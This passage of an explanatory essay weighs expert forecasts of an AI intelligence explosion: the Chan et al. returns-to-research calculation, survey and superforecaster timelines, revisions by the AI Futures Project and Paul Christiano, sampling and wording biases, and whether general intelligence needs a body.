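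The sample over-represents people already interested in the subject. Field and colleagues also defined an explosion for participants as "exponential growth in AI capabilities" that eventually needs no human help. Steady exponential growth is not an explosion in the strict sense, so some participants may have accepted a weaker claim.

### What Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors claim

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They are most confident that AI is on track to do most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They are more careful about whether this would lead to an intelligence explosion, saying that "preliminary evidence" suggests one could happen. They think the productivity gains so far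 are too small to set one off, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

Their main evidence is Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r, the returns to research. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, above the threshold of 1, but in two of the areas the 90 per cent interval extends below 1.

From these figures, the paper calculates that progress after full automation would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, if r held steady and nothing else got in the way. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation has three steps:

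1. Averaging the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.
2. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of the current pace.
3. The pace rises tenfold after eight or nine doublings, which take about 17 months in all.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers gets about 2.6 times as much done, whereas the standard model assumes that it gets less than twice as much done because researchers get in one another's way. If r stays the same but λ is 0.75, the tenfold increase takes about two and a half years, which would be less sudden but still an extraordinary acceleration.

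The estimate of 4.5 months for the first step may be too long, though, because people set the current pace. The paper estimates that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about half a million on a research task lasting up to a working day. That equals the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an AI as capable as an expert AI researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

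The paper calls the evidence on computing power mixed and the evidence on tasks that resist automation indirect, and says there is no direct evidence on how far long training runs would slow an explosion. It therefore concludes that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one. This seems justified, but it is not an independent check on Forethought's similar conclusion, since Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper. Individual authors go further. Clark puts the chance of AI that could build its own successor with no human involvement at 60 per cent or more by the end of 2028.

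### Slow medians and fast revisions

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, as well as "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In June 2026 it reported that, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

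These dates are forecasts of when AGI will arrive, not of how fast AI will improve around that time. A person could expect nothing dramatic until 2045 and a sudden explosion then. The Forecasting Research Institute also says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts repeatedly. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and reaches superintelligence during 2027. By December, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that events were moving "somewhat slower" than in the scenario (The Independent, *AI ‘could be last technology humanity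 ever builds’*). The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median forecast for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, made little further change.

Then METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, TheZvi, all the project's forecasters now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz himself gives a somewhat under 50 per cent chance that AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027.

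Kokotajlo had given acceleration of this kind only about a 4 per cent chance, so he had good reason to revise his forecast. But METR's report was the biggest single influence on the new dates, so they are not further evidence for the acceleration. The report's wide uncertainty also applies to them.

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, has changed his forecast even more. *Paul Christiano*, an earlier interview with Patel, gives his timelines as 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. In November 2026 he told Patel there was "a reasonable chance" that within a year AI would be much better than people at almost everything, as TheZvi quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Patel summarises this as a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. The earlier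 and later figures may not refer to exactly the same milestone, but he clearly expects powerful AI sooner than he did.

He argues partly by analogy with mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI brought more advances in mathematics during October than the previous decade had, and that the same could happen in machine learning. He concedes that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. This concession is large because the only sure way to tell whether a training method works at full scale is to train a large model with it.

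### How much weight to give them

None of these groups is a neutral sample. AI Impacts' fourth survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had 1,580 usable responses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey probably underrepresents staff of the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to find participants. People who enter forecasting contests may instead lean towards expecting rapid progress. Half of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less.

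Commercial interest is another reason for caution, because companies that say their products will soon do the work of their own researchers are also raising money on that prospect. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside forecaster gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6 per cent chance. But not everyone with ties to an AI company favours moving fast. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks companies should probably slow down now (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

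Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the speed of AI progress. Good guessed that his intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and the AI Futures Project decided within a year that its first model had projected progress that was too fast. But *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that AI reached a survey's median end-of-2025 forecast for FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, a full year early. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. If METR is right, that was much too low. An error in one direction is therefore a poor reason to expect the next error to be in the same direction.

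Forecasts can depend more on how a question is worded than on who answers it. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The two milestones are nearly the same, yet the answers are 56 years apart, a wider gap than the one between most of the rival forecasts. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts cannot fully explain the difference.

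Even careful readers can misunderstand a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the expert panel, first reported a 23 per cent probability for a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. A correction on its page explains that 23 per cent was the share of panellists the average expert expected to say, in 2030, that this scenario best matched events.

These forecasts show that many well-informed people take an explosion seriously, and the interviews show which obstacles they worry about, but both are poor sources for a precise probability.

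### Whether anyone asked about bodies

Neither AI Impacts' account of its 2023 survey nor Field and colleagues' list of 14 core interview questions includes one on whether general intelligence needs a body or a childhood. The definitions assume opposite answers, since high-level machine intelligence must be able to do all physical work, while the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI need not do any. Chan and colleagues allow that a system might be superhuman at scientific research but not at handling objects, so the explosion they describe does not depend on bodies.

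The poll question closest to this one comes from a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52 per cent thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19 per cent thought current methods were enough, and 26 per cent thought they might be. For superintelligence, 70 per cent expected a breakthrough to be necessary, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. But that breakthrough could as easily be a better kind of memory as a body, and automated researchers might find it. The poll also found that 22 per cent believed AGI already existed, so respondents almost certainly meant different things by the term.

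One interview participant, a start-up founder, did raise the problem of specialisation. The founder thought an explosion would become more likely as AI's abilities became more even, because a model that is weak in a necessary area could get stuck there. Field and colleagues do not list the lack of a body among the main constraints, although participants were free to mention it. This is mild evidence that AI researchers do not expect a lack of bodies to hold back AI research. But these surveys and interviews drew mainly on people who publish on machine learning or work at AI companies. Developmental psychologists, who know most about what a childhood contributes, might well have answered differently.
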